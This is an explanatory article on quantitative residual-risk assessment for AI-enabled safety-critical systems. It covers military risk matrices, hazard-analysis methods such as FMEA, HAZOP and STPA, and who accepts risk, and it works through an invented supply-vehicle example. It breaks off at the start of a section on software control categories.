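# Quantitative risk assessment for residual hazards in AI systems

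## What residual risk means in a system that uses machine learning

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's designers have put their chosen safety measures in place. This risk is never zero for an aircraft, reactor or weapon, so somebody has to estimate it and decide whether to expose people to it. Quantitative risk assessment estimates numerically how often harm will occur and how bad it will be. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) recounts that one of the first detailed assessments of this kind, in the 1970s, was of nuclear power plants. Machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from example data instead of rules that programmers write, complicates almost every step of the method.

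### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from military engineering. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, damage or loss. Severity is the magnitude of a mishap's consequences, probability is the likelihood that the mishap will occur, and risk combines the two. The current text is Change 1 to this edition, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

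The 2012 definitions include no entry for residual risk. The 2000 edition, which circulates as the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2016), used the term and required programmes to report residual mishap risk to the appropriate authority and have that authority accept it. The 2012 edition distinguishes initial risk (the first assessment of a hazard, which serves as a fixed baseline), target risk (the level the programme manager plans to reach) and event risk (the risk of a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test or the first fielding). Event risk at fielding is closest to what most engineers mean by residual risk.

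An invented example makes the terms concrete. An unmanned supply vehicle works on a military base for ten years, and 2,000 times a year it meets a person in its path. A detector finds people in the camera images. The detector is a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from data and not from a written specification. It misses the person in 1 encounter in 10,000. A miss that nothing corrects causes serious or fatal harm 1 time in 5; in the other cases the person jumps aside or comes away with a bruise. The hazard is the condition in which the vehicle is under way towards a person whom its computer has not registered, and the mishap is the collision that injures or kills. The arithmetic is short:

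2,000 encounters × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 0.04 expected mishaps a year

Over ten years that makes 0.4 expected mishaps per vehicle. This is the unguarded figure, which assumes no separate component (a guard) checks or overrides the detector. It is an expected count, not a probability. If the encounters are independent, the probability of at least one mishap in the vehicle's life is about 33 per cent, which is lower than 0.4 because a few vehicles would have two or more.

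Engineers often define risk as expected loss, which is probability multiplied by consequence. Paté-Cornell calls that definition simple but insufficient, because it suits a decision maker who cares about averages but not one who gives more weight to extremes. Suppose the vehicle also carries fuel, with a 1 in 1,000 chance over its life of an explosion that injures 400 people. The expected number of people injured is 0.4, the same as for collisions if each collision injures one person. Few base commanders would treat the two hazards as equal. She recommends keeping the whole probability distribution of losses, which shows the commander how likely losses are to exceed any given level.

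### The order of an assessment

The Department of Defense lists eight elements, starting with a document that describes the programme's approach to safety. The work that follows can be summarised in six steps.

1. Find the hazards. Analysts examine hardware, software, the interfaces between them and with people, the intended use and the surroundings, over the whole life of the system.
2. Grade each hazard by severity and probability, usually on a matrix that turns the pair into a risk level.
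3. Mitigate. The best measure is a design without the hazard. After that come design changes that make the mishap rarer or milder, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and last of all signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.
4. Estimate what remains. The team confirms that each measure is really there and that it works, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection, and grades the hazard again.
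5. Accept the remaining risk or refuse it. Someone with the authority to do so decides before the system exposes anyone to the hazard.
6. Monitor. Mishap reports and user experience may show that a risk is higher than the estimate, or bring a new hazard to light, and the revised risk then needs a fresh acceptance.

In practice the steps repeat, because a mitigation can introduce a new hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a fire suppression system, which mitigates the hazard of fire but introduces the hazard that the system itself fails. The same will hold for anything the base adds to the supply vehicle.

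### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and Bloomfield and Rushby set out their usage. A failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour that its specification states or that people reasonably expect. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a design oversight or the breakdown of a part. The fault leads to the failure through an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state.

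In the supply vehicle, the fault might be a set of training images with hardly any crouching people in it. The error is a map in the vehicle's computer that shows clear road where a person is crouching. The failure is that the vehicle drives on. The distinction is useful because an error need not become a failure. If a second sensor detects the person in time, the vehicle stops. Not every failure ends in a mishap either, and the factor of 1 in 5 accounts for this. Whether an event is called a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Missing the person is a failure of the detector but a fault within the vehicle as a whole.

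Harm can also occur when every part works as specified but the combination is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure, as opposed to a component failure, and trace many of the worst recent disasters to it, or to a small component fault that sets off a system failure. One example is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) reports that the ship's control system had the two propellers on separate throttle settings, which the bridge crew did not realise. The propellers did what their settings required, but the crew, meaning to slow down, put the ship into a turn instead, and ten people died.

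The supply vehicle could fail in the same way. Its specification might require the detector to register people up to 30 metres away and the brakes to stop a loaded vehicle within 35 metres. Both parts could pass their tests, and the vehicle could still hit a person. The 0.04 excludes this kind of accident because it counts only misses by the detector. A figure built from component failure rates therefore leaves out harm that arises between components, and the real risk may be higher. Bloomfield and Rushby nonetheless concentrate on component failures because they consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves.

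### Why a learned component disturbs the steps

Machine learning weakens the method that the Department of Defense uses in place of a failure probability for software. The Department acknowledges that even for conventional software, the probability that a single function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, and that historical data cannot supply it because each program is specific to its application. Its standard therefore requires engineers to examine software more closely the more harm it could do and the more control it has. For the most critical software, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

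Kroll and Berzins, computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School, set out the reasons in a report for the Naval Air Warfare Development Center. The report describes the problem, and the maturity of particular techniques, as of December 2022. The difficulties come from how developers make learned components, and they have changed much less since then.

One of them concerns the specification. Verification checks whether a program does what its specification requires, and validation checks whether the specification captures what people want. For a brake controller, an engineer can write down which pedal reading should produce which pressure. For the detector, the nearest thing to a specification is the labelled images and the numerical training objective, neither of which defines a person. Kroll and Berzins therefore ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify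 against?" A partial answer is to specify limits instead of behaviour, such as a top speed that the vehicle must not exceed, whatever the detector reports. Kroll and Berzins accept that such limits can support strong claims, but warn that the claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may not stay true.

The missing specification also makes mitigation harder. When a conventional program mishandles a case, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. Kroll and Berzins point out that a learned component can't be fixed pointwise, so analysts have to judge its performance in aggregate, as a rate of correct outputs. Retraining the detector on pictures of crouching people may correct that weakness but also change its behaviour elsewhere, so analysts need a new estimate after every repair.

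Machine learning also leaves residual risk because any data set is finite, while the situations that can arise in use cannot all be listed. A classifier that recognizes *n* kinds of object will eventually encounter another kind, and it will misclassify that object unless its designers gave it a workable "none of the above" option. Kroll and Berzins conclude that performance in real use is necessarily lower than laboratory estimates. It usually is, but a test set full of hard cases can make the estimate too low. Their best evidence comes from hospitals, where several systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, won early praise but then became less useful over time in the same hospital or worked less well in a different one.

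An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group of cases. Kroll and Berzins imagine a system that recognises aircraft parts. Because it sees mostly parts from fixed-wing aircraft, it could get every helicopter part wrong and still have a high overall score. Suppose, similarly, that only 10 of the supply vehicle's 2,000 yearly encounters involve someone crouching beside a pallet, and that the detector misses 1 in 50 of those people and nobody else. Its overall miss rate is still 1 in 10,000. If the depot then changes its loading routine and crouching encounters rise to 100 a year within the same total, misses rise from 0.2 to 2 a year and expected mishaps from 0.04 to 0.4 a year, even though the software is unchanged. The original estimate gave 0.4 mishaps for the vehicle's whole life. Analysts can guard against this by computing a separate error rate for each group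 of cases, but there is no general procedure for choosing the groups, so someone who knows the depot has to think of cases like the crouching loader.

The remaining difficulty is that the usual code analysis reveals little. The code that runs a neural network is a short, fairly generic program for multiplying and adding numbers. Those numbers, often millions of them, determine the network's behaviour, so an inspector who reads every line of the program learns nothing about which people the detector will miss. Kroll and Berzins describe a medical project that shows how much this can conceal. Its developers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. One of the models consisted of readable rules, which rated patients with asthma as low risk, the opposite of the medical reality. The hospitals in the data had admitted asthma patients at once, some of them straight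 into critical care, so these patients had done well. The model had learned a real pattern from accurate data. Doctors caught the mistake because they could read the rules. They rejected the project's most accurate model, a neural network, because they could not understand how it reached its predictions.

Mathematical proof can provide some assurance about learned components. Researchers have checked properties of a small neural network for aircraft collision avoidance over all its possible inputs. Kroll and Berzins regard this as real progress, though complete checks are feasible only for modest networks. A proof also needs a precisely defined property, and nobody has a precise definition of "there is a person in this image". In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby still judge it infeasible to understand learned components as thoroughly as classical assurance demands.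 Both pairs of researchers conclude that the surrounding system should be designed to cope when the learned component fails.

Machine learning also weakens the last step, monitoring. A conventional monitor compares what a component did with what it should have done, but Kroll and Berzins observe that the right answers are rarely available once a learned component is in use. For example, when the vehicle fails to detect a person who then steps out of the way, the detector has no record of that person.

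### Chance and ignorance

In a real assessment, the figure of 1 miss in 10,000 would be an estimate rather than a known fact, and the forecast of 0.4 mishaps would have two kinds of uncertainty. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the outcome of the next throw is unknown. This is aleatory uncertainty, or random variation. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are unknown, which is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. In her account, ordinary statistics generally deal only with aleatory uncertainty. Bayesian probability, which expresses a degree of belief given all available evidence, can cover both.

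For the supply vehicle, the two kinds of uncertainty lead to different forecasts even when the average is the same. A detector with a known miss rate of 1 in 10,000 will miss 2 people on average over 20,000 encounters, and the chance of five or more misses is about 5 per cent. If the engineers instead think the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 19 in 100,000, the average rate and the expected number of misses are unchanged. But the chance of five or more misses rises to about 17 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the higher rate is the true one. The person who has to accept the risk would not see this difference in a report that gave only the average.

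Testing can reduce only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. A hundred thousand representative test encounters would produce about 1 miss if the detector is the good one and about 19 if it is the bad one, so the base would learn which detector it has. It still could not predict the year of the next miss, however many tests it ran.

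## How hazards are found

The estimate of 0.04 mishaps a year for the supply vehicle covers only the hazard of an undetected person in its path. Analysts had to identify that hazard before they could estimate how often it would cause a mishap. Engineers have developed structured methods for finding hazards, so that the results depend less on which accidents the analysts happen to remember. The four methods below differ mainly in their starting point: the system's functions, its parts, the information that flows between the parts, or the commands that control the system.

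### Functional hazard analysis

A functional hazard analysis starts from a list of what the system has to do, often before the design is settled. For each function, the analysts work out what would happen if it failed or acted at the wrong moment, and they grade the worst credible result. This produces a list of the functions that matter for safety, each graded for severity and, in US military practice, for how much control its software has.

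The supply vehicle's functions might include following a route, detecting people, braking and reporting its position. If it failed to detect people, it could kill someone. An analyst would also ask whether the dispatcher uses the position report to keep people out of the vehicle's way, because losing the report would then be dangerous rather than just a nuisance.

The team can get this far without knowing whether the detector is a neural network or a laser scanner, so the method is useful early on. For the same reason, analysts using it tend to miss specific failures, such as not detecting the crouching loader from the earlier example, because the table covers them all in one line, "Fails to detect people".

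### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, the causes, the effects on the rest of the system and the controls already in place. They then score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and a higher number means a higher risk, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains in its account of FMEA for machine learning.

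In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) fills in such a table for a self-driving factory vehicle much like the supply vehicle. Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. The top entry is a vision system that misinterprets its surroundings. It scores 9 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 7 for detection, which multiply to 315. An attack that feeds misleading input to the sensors scores 10, 2 and 8, which multiply to 160. The attack has the highest severity of the four entries but the lowest total, below the 168 for a planning algorithm that cannot settle on a route, so a team working down the list would reach it last.

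The product of the scores helps a team prioritize its work, but it is not an estimate of risk such as 0.04 mishaps a year. Each score is a position on a scale, so their product has no unit. For a learned component, the likelihood score is also mostly expert opinion.

Analysts know from experience that a brake valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. They have no standard list of the conditions that could make the detector miss a person, which are open-ended and include crouching, rain or a large box carried in front of the body. Analysts also usually consider one failure at a time. They would miss the earlier mismatch between the detector's range and the braking distance, because neither part has failed.

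### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured form of group brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team goes through the design one flow at a time and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each. In a chemical plant the flow is a liquid or a gas; in software it is information. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, use a software version called SHARD, which has five guide words. Applied to the "person ahead" message that the supply vehicle's detector sends to its steering and braking computer, they give results like these:

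| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No message although someone is there | The vehicle drives on |
| Commission | A message although nobody is there | The vehicle brakes on a ramp and its load slides off |
| Early | The message comes while the person is still far away | The vehicle stops, and the person takes it for parked and walks in front of it |
| Late | The message comes too late for the brakes | The vehicle hits the person at reduced speed |
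| Value | The message puts the person two metres too far left | The vehicle swerves into the person |

The team records the causes, effects and existing safeguards for each deviation, and recommends a change where the safeguards are inadequate. Results like the "early" row justify the effort, since few people would otherwise list a cautious stop as a hazard.

Chambers proposes extra guide words for machine learning, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In the factory example, analysts use "misinterpretation" to identify the hazard of a vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space. An experienced analyst could have found this hazard using the SHARD word "value", so some of the new words are mainly reminders. "Drift" adds more, because none of the five SHARD words prompts analysts to consider performance that declines over months.

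The guide words help a team see that the message can be wrong, but they give little help in identifying which people, in which lighting, will make it wrong. Stefanakos and colleagues point out that the analysis depends on the analysts' imagination, and that its findings lose value if the finished system differs from the design they analysed. Each retraining of the detector introduces such a difference, even though the design drawings stay the same.

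### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not anything has broken. Analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to harm in some circumstances.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is death or injury. The hazard is a moving vehicle that is closer to a person than its stopping distance.
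2. Draw the control structure. A dispatcher sends routes to the vehicle's computer, which commands the motor and brakes. Cameras and wheel sensors send information back.
3. Examine each command for unsafe variants. The computer might not brake for a person. It might brake when braking does harm, as on the ramp. It might brake too late, or it might let go of the brakes too soon, for example when someone bends down behind a pallet and vanishes from the image.
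4. Find the causes and write constraints. The computer lets go too soon because it treats "no person detected" as "no person there". The team could require the vehicle to stay where it is after such a disappearance until the dispatcher has confirmed that the path is clear.

Step 3 also reveals the mismatch between detection range and braking distance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

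Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA to find hazards in MammoBot, their two-armed robot. It holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, because the radiation prevents staff from doing so. The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience of impairment. Many of the hazards they then found arose while the parts were working, from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system. The team had chosen methods that look for such hazards, so the result does not measure how common they are, but it does show that a list of broken parts would have missed many hazards.

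STPA has two weaknesses for quantitative work. It does not deal with likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* notes, so analysts have to get every number from another source. An STPA diagram can also show the learned component as a single box. When that component gives wrong answers, the cause is often how its developers collected and labelled the data, and analysts will miss this unless they include the developers in the control structure.

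### The Navy's two robots

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) describes a test of the military procedure on an invented system. The three US Navy engineers built the system in what they call a sandbox, using architecture and algorithms from real naval research. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy's weapon safety office, paid for the work because safety engineers had no guidance for machine learning.

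Two identical robots carry hazardous, valuable packages to one recipient. They ride part of the way in pickup trucks and walk the rest using satellite navigation, following a route from a mission planner that contains machine learning. Near the destination, a switch transfers navigation to a neural network that recognises the recipient's side profile. Its developers had plenty of synthetic training images but few real ones, and even the background clutter was synthetic. The street is full of people, some of whom resemble the recipient. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

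The robots must also arrive together, because the recipient will leave after taking the first package. A robot delayed by a detour around an obstacle could then hand its package to somebody else, so a late arrival is as dangerous as a recognition error.

The engineers needed a way to decide which functions deserve special treatment, and they distrusted the many competing definitions of AI. They wrote a test for what they call an "AI Type" function, with a point for each criterion:

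- The developers built the algorithm from approximations of data, such as simulations or synthetic images, and not from an equation that accurately represents the physics.
- The developers built it from samples that are only a part of the population it will meet.

One point that meets both criteria is enough, and the network that recognises the recipient meets both. To apply the first criterion, an analyst can ask whether another developer, under the same conditions, could have arrived at different statistics. The test also covers components that are not usually called machine learning. For example, a table of braking distances fitted to 200 test stops would qualify, because those stops are a sample of all the stops the vehicle will ever make. This breadth creates extra paperwork for some well-understood formulas, but it prevents developers from avoiding the test by renaming a learned component.

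Their six recommendations follow from the test. The first three add columns to the functional hazard analysis. The other three concern the subsystem hazard analysis, in which engineers study how a particular part could cause a hazard.

1. Score every safety-significant function that may contain machine learning, and name the algorithm. If it is a deep neural network, check that there is enough training data and whether the developers considered a simpler method.
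2. Verify that the function needs machine learning at all. Conventional code might do the job if the developers split the problem into smaller groups of cases.
3. Justify the function's autonomy. Record whether a person or conventional technology can check it. If not, record its weaknesses, such as its expected success rate and the origin of its training data.
4. Describe the hazards of the subsystem in a table much like the one for ordinary software.
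5. Add a column headed "Focus" to the list of engineering tasks, and use it to examine corrupted inputs. Engineers ask whether corruption calls for more or different training data, whether they can obtain such data, and whether it would represent the real effects.
6. Examine how the developers gathered and organised the training data, including whether it came from one source or several and whether it matches what the algorithm will receive in use.

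Nagy and colleagues found no gap in how the functional hazard analysis identifies which functions matter for safety. A function's severity and degree of control depend on what it does, so they stay the same when a neural network replaces ordinary code. The three new columns help engineers question the use of machine learning afterwards. The subsystem analysis did need changing, because it requires engineers to explain how the part could go wrong, and the explanation now lies largely in data. On the supply vehicle, the fifth recommendation would lead an engineer to ask what the detector does when mud covers half the lens, and whether any of its training images showed this.

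The reasoning behind the finding is convincing, but there is little empirical support for it. The sandbox was still under construction, and the engineers drew partly on their earlier research. They did not measure whether teams that ask the extra questions find more hazards. The finding also covers only the grading of functions already on the list.

### The European risk catalogue

A team can also start from a list of things that commonly go wrong. One such list is the *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (dated 9 May 2025), written by the Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID) Working Group and published by the European Defence Agency. It groups risks by life-cycle phase (design, development and deployment), with a fourth group for risks that involve people and organisations. For nearly every risk, it describes the damage, lists relevant metrics and refers to one or more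 of 16 classes of mitigation.

A typical entry, on data drift, describes a system that gradually begins to misrecognise objects because the world has changed since training. The metrics are explainability, maintainability, reliability and robustness, and the mitigations are to monitor the model and retrain or update it. A team working on the supply vehicle could go through the entries in an afternoon and would probably find something it had overlooked, such as test images that resemble the training images too closely, or staff who lose the skill of doing the job without the machine.

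The catalogue contains no probabilities or severity grades. The closest the group comes to a probability is writing that there is a "high chance" of a mediocre model. In the introduction it calls for guidelines that define risk levels by autonomy, likelihood and severity, but does not supply them. Its metrics name qualities but set no thresholds, so an analyst cannot tell from them how much reliability is enough. Unlike the Navy engineers, who start from one system's functions and end with questions about its data, the European group starts with the data and leaves the reader to work out which function and which person a given risk would affect.

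Some of the mitigations are weaker than they look. The group explains that data on rare critical situations are hard to collect, then recommends collecting data on all possible situations or creating synthetic data. Collecting the data is the difficulty the group has just described, and synthetic data can help only with situations that somebody has thought of simulating.

### The HSE proposal

Chambers proposes combining several methods to cover the gaps in each. HAZOP identifies the deviations, and a failure-mode analysis ranks them. A fault tree then shows which combinations of causes lead to a collision, and a layer-of-protection analysis tests whether the safeguards are sufficient. Chambers made the proposal in a conference presentation, and it is not HSE policy.

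The layer-of-protection analysis is where numbers enter. One scenario begins with a navigation error due to drift, at a frequency of 0.1 a year. Four safeguards stand between the error and a collision: software that detects anomalies, an operator who can take over remotely, a separate laser-based collision avoidance system and an emergency stop button. Chambers assigns them probabilities of failure on demand of 1/10, 1/10, 1/100 and 1/10:

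0.1 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.000001 collisions a year

That is ten times better than the target of 1 in 100,000 a year. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and according to the same worksheet, the anomaly detector may share the navigation software's weaknesses if both learned from similar data. If the detector always fails when the navigation does, the result is exactly 1 in 100,000, which leaves no margin. The button and the remote override both need an alert operator, so they could also fail together. Chambers concludes that independence "cannot be assumed", which makes the worksheet's result much less precise than it appears.

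Chambers also reports that most AI-related hazards originated in the data pipeline and the algorithms. This conclusion deserves less weight because the assessment left out hardware faults and faults that cross between hardware and software, which made the result almost inevitable. That exclusion would matter for the supply vehicle, since a dirty lens or a loose camera mount is a hardware fault that causes harm by impairing the detector.

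### Which method finds the most

The best evidence for choosing between methods would be the number of hazards each finds in the same learned system, but published comparisons rest mostly on judgement. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) comes closest to such a count. It compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development process and the finer workings of the learned component. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA took longer and was more complicated. The researchers, who were assessing their own method, call this unsurprising because analysts have more places to look when a model has more control actions.

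Sulaman and colleagues (2014), in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, identified 14 inadequate control commands or events in the first step of an analysis of a forward collision avoidance system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, examined the same system with FMEA and judged the two methods' results to be similar. By contrast, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is better than functional hazard analysis for systems with a lot of interacting software.

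In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues had mining staff spend a day trying four methods, including FMEA with a criticality ranking, STPA and a conventional hazard identification session. The researchers repeated the exercise for three kinds of mine automation, one of them driverless haul trucks, with eight or nine industry participants each time. Participants found similar information with every method. Average effectiveness ratings ranged from 3.70 to 3.96 out of 5, too close to rank the methods with so few participants. Participants spent about 75 minutes on each method and worked on a hypothetical site, so they had little chance of finding hazards that take days to uncover. The researchers conclude that no single method is enough and suggest combining parts of several.

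Ease of use also matters, because a team short of time will do a difficult analysis badly. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as easier to conduct and communicate than STPA. But STPA can be useful even with modest effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a software service. Google estimated in hindsight that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this estimate concerns reliability more than physical safety.

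Even full counts of hazards would need careful interpretation, because one team may record "misses a person" as a single hazard and another may split it into ten without necessarily finding anything new.

### The hazard that nobody lists

Incompleteness is the main weakness of all these methods, because a hazard that nobody lists adds nothing to the calculated risk. Suppose the supply vehicle makes 3,000 loading stops a year, and that once in 20,000 stops it sets off while a loader is still standing in front of it, too close for the cameras to see. If 1 in 5 of these events causes serious or fatal harm, they add 0.03 mishaps a year:

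3,000 stops × 1/20,000 × 1/5 = 0.03 expected mishaps a year

The true total is 0.07, but the assessment still gives 0.04. Further tests of the detector will make the 0.04 more precise but won't bring it closer to 0.07. Omitting a hazard always makes the total too low, whereas a wrong estimate for a listed hazard may make it too high or too low.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that without a systematic method, developers cannot be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. This is reasonable, but it does not show that a systematic method would make them certain. Two lists from defence researchers illustrate how hard it is to include every hazard. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, include the danger that an AI decision aid chooses the wrong action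 when another system disagrees with it. The TAID Working Group discusses coordination between AI systems in its introduction, but its catalogue has no entry for such a disagreement.

Comparing two independent lists of hazards gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team lists 20 hazards for the supply vehicle, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so about 5 remain to be found. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to think of is usually hard for the other. The calculation also does not show how dangerous the missing hazards are.

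Designers can rely less on the list by setting limits, such as the top speed mentioned earlier. At walking pace, most collisions will do less harm, including those nobody foresaw. A speed limit does not protect against a fuel explosion, so someone still has to identify that hazard.

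## How safety standards grade risk and decide who accepts it

After listing hazards, a team has to decide which ones a program manager may accept and which need a more senior person's agreement. The US military decides this using the matrix of severity and probability in MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, 2012). British law relies more on a duty to keep reducing risk, and several civil industries use numerical targets.

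### The American risk matrix

The analyst first assigns the possible mishap to one of four severity categories. One matching criterion is enough. Leaving aside damage to the environment, which has its own criteria, they are:

- Catastrophic (1): death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical (2): permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
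- Marginal (3): an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible (4): an injury or illness that costs no working day, or a smaller loss.

The analyst then chooses a probability level. The Department defines the levels in words and gives numerical thresholds only as an example, in an appendix that is not mandatory. Together, severity and probability determine the risk level:

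| Probability level and example threshold | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
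| Improbable (E): below 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated (F), is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard to that level.

A collision with the supply vehicle can kill, so the hazard is Catastrophic. The unguarded vehicle has 0.4 expected mishaps over its ten-year life and a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Both figures exceed 1 in 10, so the hazard is Frequent and the risk is High. Engineers write this combination as 1A, the worst in the table. To leave the High band, the team would have to reduce expected mishaps 400-fold, to below 0.001. A better detector could achieve this alone only if it missed fewer than 1 person in 4 million. A Medium rating would require a 400,000-fold reduction. The hazard cannot be rated Low, because that rating appears only in the column for negligible harm.

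The verbal definitions lead to a different probability level. They describe a Frequent mishap as likely to occur often in the life of an item, and an Occasional one as likely to occur at some time. A vehicle with 0.4 expected mishaps fits Occasional better. The risk of a Catastrophic hazard is High at either level, but if the worst outcome were a Critical injury, the risk would be High under the numerical definitions and only Serious under the verbal ones.

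The risk level also depends on the unit of exposure. The Department allows programmes to measure probability per item life, year of service, flight hour or mile, or in other ways. The vehicle's figure is 0.04 per year, which is Probable, so the risk is still High. Measured per encounter, the figure is 1 in 50,000, which is Remote, and the risk drops to Serious. Programmes have to document their numerical definitions, so a careful reader can find out which unit was used, but the code 1D does not include it.

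### Who accepts each level

The risk level determines the risk owner, the person or body with authority to accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's instruction on engineering defence systems, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of the service concerned, or to the Defense Acquisition Executive for the whole department. Serious risks go to someone at the level of a program executive officer, who typically oversees a group of related programmes. The program manager can accept Medium and Low risks.

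A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. When a system enters service, the representative is a command or agency that represents its users. For a test or demonstration, it is the command or agency responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. The representative must have comparable standing to the risk owner, so that a junior officer does not have to challenge an executive.

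The scheme sets no upper limit on the risk that can be accepted. The acquisition executive could accept the supply vehicle at 0.4 expected mishaps if the user representative agreed. The table also gives program managers a reason to prefer calculation methods that produce lower risk ratings, because they are responsible for cost and schedule and can accept a Medium risk without asking a superior.

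Organisations can tailor the matrix if their service approves. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the U.S. Air Force counts the standard's Medium and Low risks as Low. This includes a fatal accident with a probability below one in a million, which the standard rates Medium. A squadron commander or director approves these Low risks, and the centre reviews them every three years or when the system changes.

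### Cox's objection to risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can put risks in the wrong order. The American matrix can do so by a wide margin. Suppose two hazards threaten only equipment. Over the system's life, the first has a 2 in a million probability of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $20. The second has a 9 in 10,000 probability of causing a $9 million loss, so the expected loss is $8,100. Both probabilities are Remote, but the first loss is Catastrophic, which makes the risk Serious, while the second is Critical, which makes the risk Medium. A program executive officer therefore has to decide whether to accept the $20 risk, while the program manager can accept the one that is about 400 times as large.

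The error comes partly from the width of the Remote band, which covers a factor of a thousand. Narrower bands would reduce it, but Cox showed that a matrix can get every comparison between two levels wrong. For example, a matrix might score severity and probability from 0 to 1 and rate a hazard Low if both scores are below 0.5 and Medium if only one is above 0.5. If worse accidents are rarer, so that each hazard's severity and probability add up to 0.75, every Medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every Low one. A hazard with severity 0.4 and probability 0.35 is Low and has an expected loss of 0.14, while a hazard with severity 0.1 and probability 0.65 is Medium and has an expected loss of only 0.065. A manager would compare these hazards more accurately by choosing at random than by using the matrix. The exact relationship is artificial, but worse accidents are usually rarer.

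Defenders of the matrix usually reply that its purpose is to assign decisions, which does not require ranking risks exactly. They say its bias towards severity is deliberate, because an organisation may want a senior official to look at anything that could kill. Paté-Cornell's argument against relying on expected loss alone supports this. The reply works well for the $20 risk, where the only loss is an executive's time. It works less well for the $8,100 risk, which the executive never sees, and it does not justify dividing a programme's safety budget according to the matrix's colours.

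Even as a way of allocating decisions, the matrix depends on how analysts divide up the hazards. If the supply vehicle's collision hazard had a probability of 4 in 1,000, it would be High. Analysts could instead list it as five equally likely hazards, one each for people who are walking, crouching, carrying boxes, climbing down from a truck or standing in shadow. Each would then have a probability of 8 in 10,000 and be only Serious, so the acquisition executive would see none of them. A programme can prevent this by recording each hazard's estimated probability beside its level and adding up the probabilities of hazards that lead to the same mishap.

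### Why software has its own grades

Because a failure probability for software is so hard to determine, the Department replaces it with the degree of control that the software has. There are five software control categories:

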